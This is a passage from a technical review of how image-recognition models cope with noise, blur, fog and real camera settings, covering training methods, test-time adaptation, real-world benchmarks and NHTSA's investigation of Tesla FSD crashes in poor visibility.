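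which is a motion blur three pixels long. Removing the blur function from the training software therefore had not removed blur from the training pictures.

To measure such resemblance, they ran clean and altered pictures through a trained network and recorded the average change t̄ in its last hidden layer. The distance between a training method and a corruption c is then

d = min ‖t̄(a) − t̄(c)‖, over 100,000 random alterations a that the method produces

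The measure uses only the distance from a corruption to the closest training alteration. In a test with impulse noise, this distance predicted error better than the average distance did, because the error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise. Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The correlation was weak for brightness, perhaps because the measure represents brightness poorly.

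Varied training alterations are the better choice for a distortion that nobody foresaw, because they are more likely to include one that resembles it. Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few similar edits helped much more than adding many dissimilar ones hurt. PRIME, which Modas describes, follows this approach by making highly random changes to an image's colours, geometry and frequencies. But a developer can't measure how far an unknown distortion is from the training alterations, so variety improves the odds of robustness without guaranteeing it. A model with a low error on ImageNet-C could still perform badly in glare if nothing in its training looked like glare.

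Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate test set of corruptions unlike those used to tune the model, just as developers hold back test photographs. Developers can then check whether the gains in robustness extend to other corruptions. Mintun and colleagues argue that it is easy to fit a training method to ImageNet-C because the benchmark has only 15 corruptions.

### Adversarial training as a remedy

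Adversarial training replaces random distortions with the worst small change the developer can find. It minimises

E[ max loss(f(x + δ), y) ], over all changes δ no longer than ε

For each training picture, the software repeatedly adjusts the perturbation δ to increase the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered picture. With ten adjustments per picture, training takes about eleven times as much computation.

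Given the geometry of noise, this should help against independent sensor noise. With a flat edge and σ = 0.1, moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 3 in 10 million. The same reasoning does not extend to fog, because fog that changes every value by 40 levels moves the photograph a distance of 61, more than a hundred times a training radius of 0.5.

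Experimental results are fairly consistent with this. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved results on noise and blur but worsened them on fog and contrast. They attributed this to both methods making a network less sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail, where much of the noise is, and more dependent on the coarse, low-frequency structure that fog and contrast alter. The 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues is also evidence against adversarial training.

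Some variants of adversarial training do better. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, discrete adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 41.1%. This gain is modest, and developers who care only about accidental distortions can use methods that require less computation.

### Pretraining on very large collections

Developers can also train a model on hundreds of millions of varied pictures before adapting it to a particular task. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 trained on web photographs with rough, unchecked labels. It got 38.1% of ImageNet-C pictures and 39.2% of ImageNet-C-bar pictures wrong. Networks of this design trained only on ImageNet get roughly half of ImageNet-C pictures wrong.

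This gain, unlike those from Patch Gaussian, barely shrinks on the dissimilar corruptions. The errors of four other networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation changed by −3.4 to +0.1 points from one set to the other, which also suggests that the dissimilar corruptions are not harder in general. Large image collections probably help because they contain many lighting conditions, cameras and file formats. Few manufacturers can afford to train such a model from scratch, but many can start from a published one.

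### Cleaning the picture first

A denoiser D turns a distorted picture x′ into an estimate of the clean picture x, and the classifier then outputs f(D(x′)). The developer usually trains D on pairs of clean and distorted pictures to minimise the average squared difference between D(x′) and x. Noise2Noise needs no clean originals, because it trains the denoiser to predict a second noisy photograph of a scene from the first. The second photograph's noise is unpredictable and averages zero, so the best prediction is the clean scene.

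Denoising images before classifying them has the advantage that the classifier can stay as it is. However, a denoiser that produces good-looking pictures may still remove what the classifier needs. If it smooths away a distant traffic light that covers 20 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels, the other 99.96% of the pixels can still be perfect, and the average squared difference from the clean image hardly changes. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, similarly call pixel reconstruction an indirect objective for recognition.

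Some researchers try to restore the classifier's internal description of a distorted picture instead of the picture itself. They start with two identical copies of a pretrained network, a teacher and a student. They give the clean picture to the teacher, which stays fixed, and the distorted version to the student. They then train the student to match the teacher's descriptions of the whole picture and of each patch, as well as the weight the teacher gives each patch. This stage needs no labels. Afterwards, they train the student to classify labelled pictures with the same distortion.

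| Distortion, same in training and test | Ordinary training on distorted pictures (%) | With the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Strong blur | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.3 | 81.9 |

These are accuracies on 100 ImageNet categories. Matching only the description of the whole picture provides 70 to 90% of the gain in the last three rows. An older method did better on missing pixels, with 83.9%. The gains were much larger on a collection of tissue images with tumours, where accuracy with 90% of pixels missing rose from 56% to 76%.

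Alexis and colleagues gave both methods the same labels, but the student also had an extra round of training and a teacher that saw clean pictures. The student still did better when the distortions were stronger than in training. The researchers did not test it on unseen types, because they trained and tested each student on the same distortion. A car would need a separate student for each type of distortion and a way to choose between them, and none would suit a picture with both noise and blur. The researchers name mixed and unknown distortions as an open problem.

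### Stable filters and early training

Two methods from 2026 concentrate on a network's first layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges. S&D, from Yang and colleagues, treats each filter in these layers as the end of a "pathway" from the picture to an output. If P(x) is the output for picture x and h(x) is a corrupted copy, the sensitivity of the pathway is

‖P(x) − P(h(x))‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

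In ResNet-18, switching off the more sensitive half of the first layer's pathways left a smaller gap between accuracy on clean and corrupted inputs than switching off the less sensitive half. S&D turns this observation into a training method. During the first few rounds of training, it looks for filters whose outputs stay similar under contrast changes and added noise. It keeps the most stable half, replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of the stable ones, and freezes them all while the other layers continue to learn.

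The distortion used for the selection affects the result. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 2.0 points when the selection used contrast changes and noise, but by only 0.3 when it used colour changes. Mintun and colleagues' finding about resemblance would predict such a difference. Results also vary by chance. In eight repetitions of S&D, accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, although every run was above the ordinary network's 32.9%.

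A second paper by Yang, Shi and colleagues, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), compared what ResNet-18's layers produce for clean and corrupted images as training proceeds. In the first layers, the two outputs were most alike early in training and then drifted apart. The paper proposes two remedies. Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) freezes the first layers after a short period of training. Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR) restores an early copy of them later and then lets them change only slowly. Neither method uses corrupted images in training, so every corruption in the test is new to the network. On ImageNet-C, EPS raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and AWR raised it to 43.1%.

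The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. When the researchers froze the first layers at different points between 0 and 40 rounds of training, earlier freezing worked slightly better. Layers frozen at 0 rounds keep their random starting values, so they have learned nothing that freezing could preserve. Some of the benefit may therefore come from preventing these layers from fitting fine details of clean pictures.

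The table shows how both approaches change ResNet-50's results. A negative change means an improvement in mean corruption error (mCE) but a loss in clean accuracy. Dropout, a common method, switches off random parts of a network during training.

| Method added | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar | Clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | −4.3 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| EPS, with AugMix | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
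| AWR, with AugMix | −2.8 | +1.1 | −2.0 |
| EPS, with dropout | −3.4 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| AWR, with AutoAugment | −3.5 | −0.3 | −2.1 |

In every row, the gain on ImageNet-C is at least twice the gain on the dissimilar corruptions. This is true even for EPS and AWR, which involve no training on corrupted images, so resemblance between training and test pictures can't fully explain the difference. The methods may be better suited to damage to fine texture, which is common in ImageNet-C. Gains on synthetic weather also do not carry over reliably to real weather. With S&D, the segmentation model DeepLabV3+ improved by 3.0 points on artificially corrupted street scenes but by only 0.1 on photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow.

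### Adapting the model during use

Unlike the methods described so far, test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model while it is in use, to suit the pictures it receives and without using their labels. The simplest form changes only the normalisation steps inside the network. Each step subtracts a mean μ from an internal value z and divides the result by a standard deviation s. Both statistics normally come from the training pictures, but the adapted version recalculates them from the latest batch, often 64 pictures.

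This works very well for evenly spread fog. The fog formula turns each brightness x into τ·x + A·(1 − τ), so a weighted sum of pixels z becomes τ·z + c for some constant c. The batch's mean becomes τ·μ + c and its standard deviation τ·s, which gives

(τ·z + c − τ·μ − c) / (τ·s) = (z − μ) / s

The next layer receives exactly the same input as it would without fog. Sensor noise does not cancel in this way, and real fog is thicker in front of distant objects.

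Tent, a widely used method, also adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its answers more confident. It minimises the entropy −Σ p·log p of the answer probabilities, which is 0.67 for a 60:40 split between two labels and 0.33 for a 90:10 split. The idea is that confident answers are usually right.

Yang and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with the corruption changing over time. Recalculating the normalisation gave 31.5% accuracy, Tent gave 37.3%, and the best method, RMT, gave 42.2%. Starting from a network trained with S&D raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points, so combining better training with adaptation can help.

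Adaptation can also ruin a working model. If half the pictures in a batch are clear and half foggy, and an internal value averages 10 for the clear pictures and 16 for the foggy ones, the recalculated mean is 13, which is wrong for both. If a car waits behind a lorry, every picture in the batch from its camera shows the lorry, and normalisation may subtract part of the evidence for it. Minimising entropy has a worse flaw, because a model can reach zero entropy by answering "dog" with complete certainty for every picture. Small errors can push the model towards giving the same answer every time, and each update builds on the last.

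Ori Press and colleagues found in 2023 that, on long streams of changing corruptions, all but one of the leading adaptation methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Regularly resetting the model to its original weights prevented this decline, though each reset also discards anything useful the model has learned. Adaptation also complicates testing. If a manufacturer runs 29,956 tests without a failure, the results are evidence only about the weights it tested, which the car stops using after the first update.

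### What the gains cost

Some of these methods need almost no extra computation, while others need much more. S&D adds about a third of a second to selected training rounds that take 38 minutes each, and adds nothing once the model is in use. AugMix needs roughly three times as much computation per picture during training, because the network processes the original and two mixtures. Tent adds computation while the product is in use, and calculating its updates takes about twice as much work as classifying the pictures.

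A loss of clean accuracy matters more when distortions are rare. For the plain ResNet-50, S&D lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.5. If a share q of the pictures in use is as distorted as ImageNet-C and the rest are clean, the method pays off when

3.5·q > 1.2·(1 − q)

or when q is above about 26%. A phone that takes mostly clear pictures would do better without it, unless errors on distorted pictures are much more costly than others.

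The manufacturer could also keep both networks and switch between them. Yang and colleagues tried this, using a simple test of whether the first layer's output looks like that of a distorted picture. The pair scored 75.6% on clean pictures, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary network and 74.5% for the one trained with S&D. This approach needs memory for a second network, and the switch can choose the wrong one.

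Making a model more robust to one distortion may also make it less robust to another. The table shows corruption errors for a ResNet-50 trained with a stronger procedure. S&D lowered this model's mean corruption error (mCE) from 66.5 to 61.5.

| | Gaussian noise | Pixelation | Contrast | Snow | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without S&D | 67.5 | 80.7 | 46.3 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 46.4 |
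| With S&D | 57.0 | 54.7 | 45.9 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 50.2 |

The trade-off varies between networks. For ConvNeXt-base, S&D improved the result in fog from 50.8 to 44.3 but slightly worsened the results for pixelation and elastic stretching. A manufacturer that sells cars in a foggy region therefore has to test each combination of network and method in fog.

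## Tests with real cameras, lighting and weather

Most evidence on robustness comes from clear photographs corrupted with software, because effects such as synthetic fog are easy to add and repeat. Models in cars, clinics and phones have to handle real distortions, so researchers have checked whether scores on synthetic corruptions predict accuracy on images changed by real light, lenses and weather. Their results differ, partly because they used "real" to describe different kinds of test.

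### New photographs and effective robustness

In the largest comparison, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Like the relative corruption error on ImageNet-C, their measure separates robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β to 78 standard models, which gives the accuracy to expect on a new test set from a model's accuracy on the ordinary one. Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond that expectation:

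ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary ImageNet pictures and acc₂ its accuracy on the new set.

Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures usually reach 70% on the new ones, and those with 90% usually reach 82%. A model that scores 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points, because 75% is 5 above the usual 70%. A model that scores 90% and 76% has −6, but it is still the better choice because it is more accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new pictures that a training method causes, and consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

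Few methods passed. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much larger collections helped most consistently, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one network trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing.

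This is strong evidence that a low error on ImageNet-C does not make a model robust in general, but much weaker evidence about sensors. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs of new objects and scenes, with no added noise or fog, so a method that helps a network recognize noisy images has little to improve there. Taori and colleagues also point out that an average over many corruptions may predict robustness poorly even if some individual corruptions predict it well.

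Their video tests are closer to what a moving camera records. They scored each model on its worst answer among about 20 neighbouring frames that look alike to people. On one of two video collections, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on those worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

### Real blur

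Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested models on photographs with real blur in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 categories. They compared errors on these pictures with errors on the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Error on synthetic blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
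|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| A larger collection (ImageNet-21K) | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

The networks rank almost identically in the two columns, and every method that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on real blur. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real distortions, at least for ranking models on blur. But the best combination removed 20 points of error on synthetic blur and only 7 on real blur, so a manufacturer that relied on the synthetic result would expect almost three times the actual benefit.

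With 1,000 pictures, each error rate has a typical sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference between AugMix and DeepAugment on real blur is too small to be meaningful. The pictures also have no sharp versions for comparison, so the test can't show how much the blur itself reduced accuracy. Some of the errors may be due to unusual subjects or poor light.

The same paper also tests the effect of changing cameras. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop in Google Street View images from North America. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of pictures from the newer camera system it was trained on and 28.6% of pictures from an older one. It misclassified 56.7% of pictures from France, where shops look different. Changing the camera increased errors far less than changing the country, though two generations of Google's street camera are probably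 more alike than a phone's camera and a car's.

### Real weather on the road

ACDC is a collection of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how well segmentation models do on ACDC and on synthetic corruptions. The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.78 to 0.86 for average accuracy per category and 0.69 to 0.77 for the share of all pixels labeled correctly.

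Results for individual corruptions are less consistent. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), scores on synthetic snow correlate strongly with scores on ACDC, but scores on synthetic fog and brightness correlate only weakly. This may be partly because the fog in ImageNet-C does not vary with distance. Another reason may be that the comparison uses ACDC as a whole, and a model's performance in fog may not predict its performance at night or in rain.

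*SemSegBench & DetecBench* goes too far in concluding that researchers no longer need to photograph bad conditions. Good models tend to score well on everything, so scores on synthetic corruptions and scores in real weather can be highly correlated even if the corruptions do not measure robustness to weather. Taori and colleagues subtracted the expected accuracy for this reason. A high correlation between models also does not guarantee that an improvement on synthetic corruptions carries over to real conditions. For example, the gain from S&D on artificially corrupted street scenes almost vanished in real bad weather.

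### One picture, many camera settings

Photographs from Flickr or the road differ in subject as well as in lighting and camera. Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES to keep the subject fixed. They displayed pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used automatic exposure and 27 manual settings, which combined three sensitivities (ISO), three shutter speeds and three apertures.

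ResNet-50 classifies 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. On the photographs of the screen, its accuracy depended almost entirely on the settings.

| Ceiling lamps | Five best settings (%) | Five worst settings (%) | Automatic exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 79.0 | 4.5 | 34.4 |
| Off | 78.5 | 6.2 | 30.0 |

Automatic exposure did worse than the average of all 27 manual settings, which was 50.2%. Baek and colleagues attribute this to cameras setting exposure to look good to people rather than to suit a neural network. But a bright screen in a dark room is also an unusual scene, and a camera that measures light over the whole frame could easily expose the screen badly.

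They also compared synthetic alterations with real ones by training a ResNet-50 further on different pictures.

| Further training on | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, cropped and flipped | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same with digital edits, including AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half ordinary pictures, half ImageNet-ES photographs | 51.8 | 55.8 |
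| Half ImageNet-ES photographs, plus the digital edits | 57.9 | 53.7 |

The digital edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points and slightly lowered it on the real photographs. Training on real photographs did nearly the reverse. These results are weaker evidence against synthetic training than they first appear, for two reasons. The training photographs came from the same camera, screen and room as the test photographs, so the network may have learned the peculiarities of that setup. Also, a published ResNet-50 that had used AugMix and DeepAugment in its original training scored 61.4% across the 27 settings, against 50.2% for the standard one. But Baek and colleagues also list a larger training collection for that network, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the edits helped.

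### Choosing settings for the model

If a different exposure can turn 34% accuracy into 79%, it may be cheaper to adjust the camera than to train a better network. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, proposed a method called Lens that does this in three steps:

1. Photograph the scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.
2. Run the model on every photograph.
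3. Keep the photograph for which the model gives its top answer the highest probability.

Lens needs no labels and does not change the model's weights. To test it on objects that do not emit light, the researchers photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six kinds of lighting to make a second collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. The table shows average accuracy over twelve models.

| Choice of settings | Screen, ImageNet-ES (%) | Prints, ImageNet-ES-Diverse (%) |
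|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random manual setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Best single setting, chosen with hindsight | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture and model, chosen with hindsight | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens beat automatic exposure by about 26 points on both collections, but on the prints it beat one well-chosen fixed setting by only 1.5 points. Most of its advantage on the prints came from avoiding a bad automatic exposure, and little came from adapting to each scene.

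The last row overstates the remaining potential because it counts a picture as correct if the model is right on any of the 27 photographs. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing right on each photograph would succeed at least once in 27 attempts 75% of the time.

Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Using only the 18 settings with the fastest shutter speeds cuts this to 0.16 seconds. For EfficientNet-B0, a small network, the faster version was just as accurate on the screen (78.6% versus 77.8%) but worse on the prints (31.4% versus 39.6%). Lens also needs a model's confidence to indicate whether its answer is likely to be right. The compressed vision-language model that Erol tested assigned almost full confidence to every answer, right or wrong, so Lens would have very little basis for choosing.

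### How much the set-up contributes

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) asked whether the advantage of Lens comes from how the prints had been photographed. They printed 20 of the 1,000 pictures at two sizes, photographed each print at two zoom levels under five light levels, and ran the same twelve model configurations. They also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) without using prints.

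| Set-up | Automatic exposure (%) | Lens (%) | Best single setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
| Scale models | 62.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 |

Lens loses its advantage in every new set-up. Printing the picture larger raised accuracy by more than 30 points with the same camera and lighting, a larger gain than most training methods achieve. Accuracy on such a benchmark therefore depends as much on the print as on the model.

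The cause is still unknown. In the original collection, the automatic exposures look darker and blurrier. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the camera may have measured the light over a large white background and so made the small print too dark, but they can't confirm this without the uncropped photographs. Differences in printing, lighting or camera could also be the cause. They photographed a small print with a wide view to resemble the original set-up, and automatic exposure still did almost twice as well.

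The new results weaken the claim that choosing settings for the model generally beats automatic exposure. They also weaken the claim by Baek, Han and colleagues that good settings can make up for a fiftyfold difference in model size. Their example was EfficientNet-B3 with Lens, which had beaten the larger OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure. In all four new print set-ups, OpenCLIP-h won by 10 to 37 points. The critique did not repeat the test with a screen, but the poor automatic exposures in ImageNet-ES now need the same check.

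Exposure still matters a great deal, since random settings were far worse than automatic exposure in all four print set-ups. But the results don't show that automatic exposure is better than Lens. On prints, the two differ by at most 1.6 points, and the test used only 20 pictures. The scale-model test had just 12 combinations of object and lighting for each machine-learning model, so a gap of 11 points there amounts to little more than one extra error per model.

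### Phones that disagree about the same scene

A model can give different answers for photographs of the same scene taken by two cameras, even when each camera chooses its own settings well. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and MobileNetV2 classified the photographs from all five phones.

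Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14 to 17% of the pictures, the model was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on at least one other's. Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. It can't be worked out from accuracy alone. If the model is right on 60 of 100 pictures from each of two phones, they may be the same 60, which makes the instability zero, or only 20 may be the same, which makes it 80%.

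The researchers then varied one part of the process at a time:

| What differed | Instability |
|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 9.7% |
| Software that turns raw sensor data into a picture | 14.1% |
| Phone's processor and operating system | 0.6% |

Lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 changed accuracy only from 54.0% to 54.5%, although the answers for some pictures switched between right and wrong. The processor and operating system had a small effect that disappeared with PNG files, so it probably came from how phones decode JPEG files.

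Cidon and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between phones to image processing and compression, but their follow-up test casts some doubt on this. When they took raw images from the two phones that allowed it and processed them identically, instability fell by only 11.5% of its previous level. They suggest that a phone's "raw" image may already have had some processing. Differences between lenses and sensors, or random noise, could also explain the small drop. Two photographs taken a second apart by one untouched phone received the labels "bubble" and "water bottle".

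Further training helped more. Ordinary training on one phone's photographs reduced the instability between two phones to about 7%. Adding a penalty for describing matching photographs from the two phones differently reduced it to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with only ten photographs per category from the second phone. Using random changes of colour, contrast and compression instead of a second phone's photographs gave 4.5%. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit with few or no photographs from a second phone, at least for the two phones and five categories of object tested.

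### Cameras, lidar and radar in fog

A car can combine sensors that fog affects differently. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, to the object and back, so the share that returns is roughly the square of the share of contrast a camera keeps. If the camera keeps 37% of its clear-air contrast, the lidar receives about 14% of its clear-air light. Droplets near the lidar also reflect some pulses and create false points. Car radar uses wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely weakens it. But radar measures direction coarsely. A radar that cannot separate objects less than two degrees apart may merge a pedestrian 50 metres away with a parked car 1.5 metres to the side.

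In 2020, Mario Bijelic and colleagues published a dataset of real driving recordings. They drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera that uses timed flashes, and made further recordings in a fog chamber. Weather often degraded one sensor much more than another. A system trained to combine the sensors in clear weather may rely on the wrong one in bad weather, because the sensors nearly always agreed in its training data. To address this, they designed a network that gives more weight to a sensor where its measurements contain more information, so a uniformly grey patch in the camera image has little influence.

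Extreme weather was so rare on these drives that the researchers did not consider the collection suitable for training and used it mainly for testing. The drives also covered only ten thousand kilometres, or about 6,200 miles, far short of the 275 million miles that the zero-failure bound requires for human-level safety.

### Few objects, few cameras and no rare events

The 54,000 manual test photographs in ImageNet-ES show only 1,000 different pictures, so they provide only 1,000 tests of whether a model fails on certain subjects regardless of exposure. If none of the pictures causes such a failure, the upper bound on the share of subjects that would is 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With no failures among 20 prints, the bound is 14%, and with none among four objects, it is 53%.

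The same calculation applies to cameras. If a network works well on five phone models picked at random, it could still work badly on up to 45% of phone models, at 95% confidence. ImageNet-ES used a single camera, so its results give almost no information about other cameras.

Screens and prints are also flat, so fog and focus blur don't vary with distance as they would in a real scene, and the pictured objects don't cast shadows or reflect a lamp as a wet road does. These tests don't share a scale of severity either. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that studies with real cameras are closer to the physical causes of a distortion than synthetic benchmarks are, but usually can't be matched to the benchmarks' severity levels. For example, an engineer can't look up whether an ISO of 16,000 in dim light is milder than noise of severity 3.

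Rare combinations of conditions are the hardest to cover in testing. If low sun, a wet road and a dirty lens each independently affect one picture in 100, all three occur together in one picture in a million. Testers can stage that combination in a laboratory, but only if they think of it, and the staged test won't show how often it occurs on the road.

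## What failures in deployed systems show

Deployed systems encounter conditions that testers did not anticipate, and their users may be tired, rushed or too trusting. Crash reports, clinic visits and recalls reveal some of the resulting failures. This evidence covers real sensors and real users together, which no benchmark does, but it seldom includes how many times the system worked.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

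Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone; Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced its degradation detection system as part of that change. The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation because four Teslas had crashed with FSD on after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of them had killed a pedestrian (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

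In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, counts nine crashes and still one death. For the second stage, NHTSA added newer model years, which raised the estimated number of cars from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. It also listed six more recent incidents that may be related.

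| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports it to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation, citing four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it, citing nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |

At first, NHTSA alleged that FSD failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The allegation now concerns only its detection of degraded camera visibility, so FSD need not be able to drive in thick fog, but it must recognise when it can't and alert the driver in time. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD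 lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. It might not have prevented those three, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway. Because nine is a small sample, the share of all poor-visibility crashes that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7% to 70%, at 95% confidence, even if these nine were typical. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its stated concern covers both the original system and the updated one.

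An NHTSA investigation does not establish that a defect exists. The agency refers to an "alleged defect" and to data that "raise concerns", and it can close an engineering analysis without a recall. However, Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this stage as often the last before a recall.

### How early an alert has to come

Many of the 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) are ones an engineer would make to evaluate any degradation detector. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching off.

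Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) enters a dust cloud 150 metres before a stationary lorry that its cameras can't see. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 64 metres, so the car must start braking within 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds, to stop in time. If the system needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the dust and 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, braking begins after 3.5 seconds and the car hits the lorry at about 59 km/h. An alert 0.7 seconds earlier would have prevented the collision, if the driver was paying attention.

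NHTSA also wants to know how often two versions of the detector were right, missed a detection or raised a false alarm, and how many of their training examples showed fog, glare or dust. These counts matter because thick fog is rare. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 stretches of road, of which 1,000 are foggy. It recognises 950 of the foggy ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Drivers then receive 990 false warnings and 950 correct ones, so more than half of the warnings are wrong, although the detector misses only 5% of the foggy stretches. Raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms but make it miss more fog.

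Tesla appears to have faced this trade-off. NHTSA asks what the company did to reduce needless braking linked to poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert may annoy drivers less when it is wrong, but a driver looking away from the screen is less likely to notice it.

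NHTSA also asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where Tesla knows it. These figures would show how the system's performance varies with physical conditions. The agency also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limitations of using cameras alone. The document's contents are not public.

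### Tesla's position

According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that its "direct photon counting" breakthrough eliminates camera degradation from glare. If the term means that FSD uses raw sensor values from before the usual image processing, the claim is plausible for some glare, because raw data may keep differences that clipping removes from an ordinary image file. But raw data can't restore detail where the sensor itself has saturated, or contrast that fog or dust removed before the light reached the lens.

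Tesla also has a reason for doing without radar. Jalopnik quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Radar can have that effect if a system relies on the wrong sensor, but the argument is weakest in fog, which barely affects radar.

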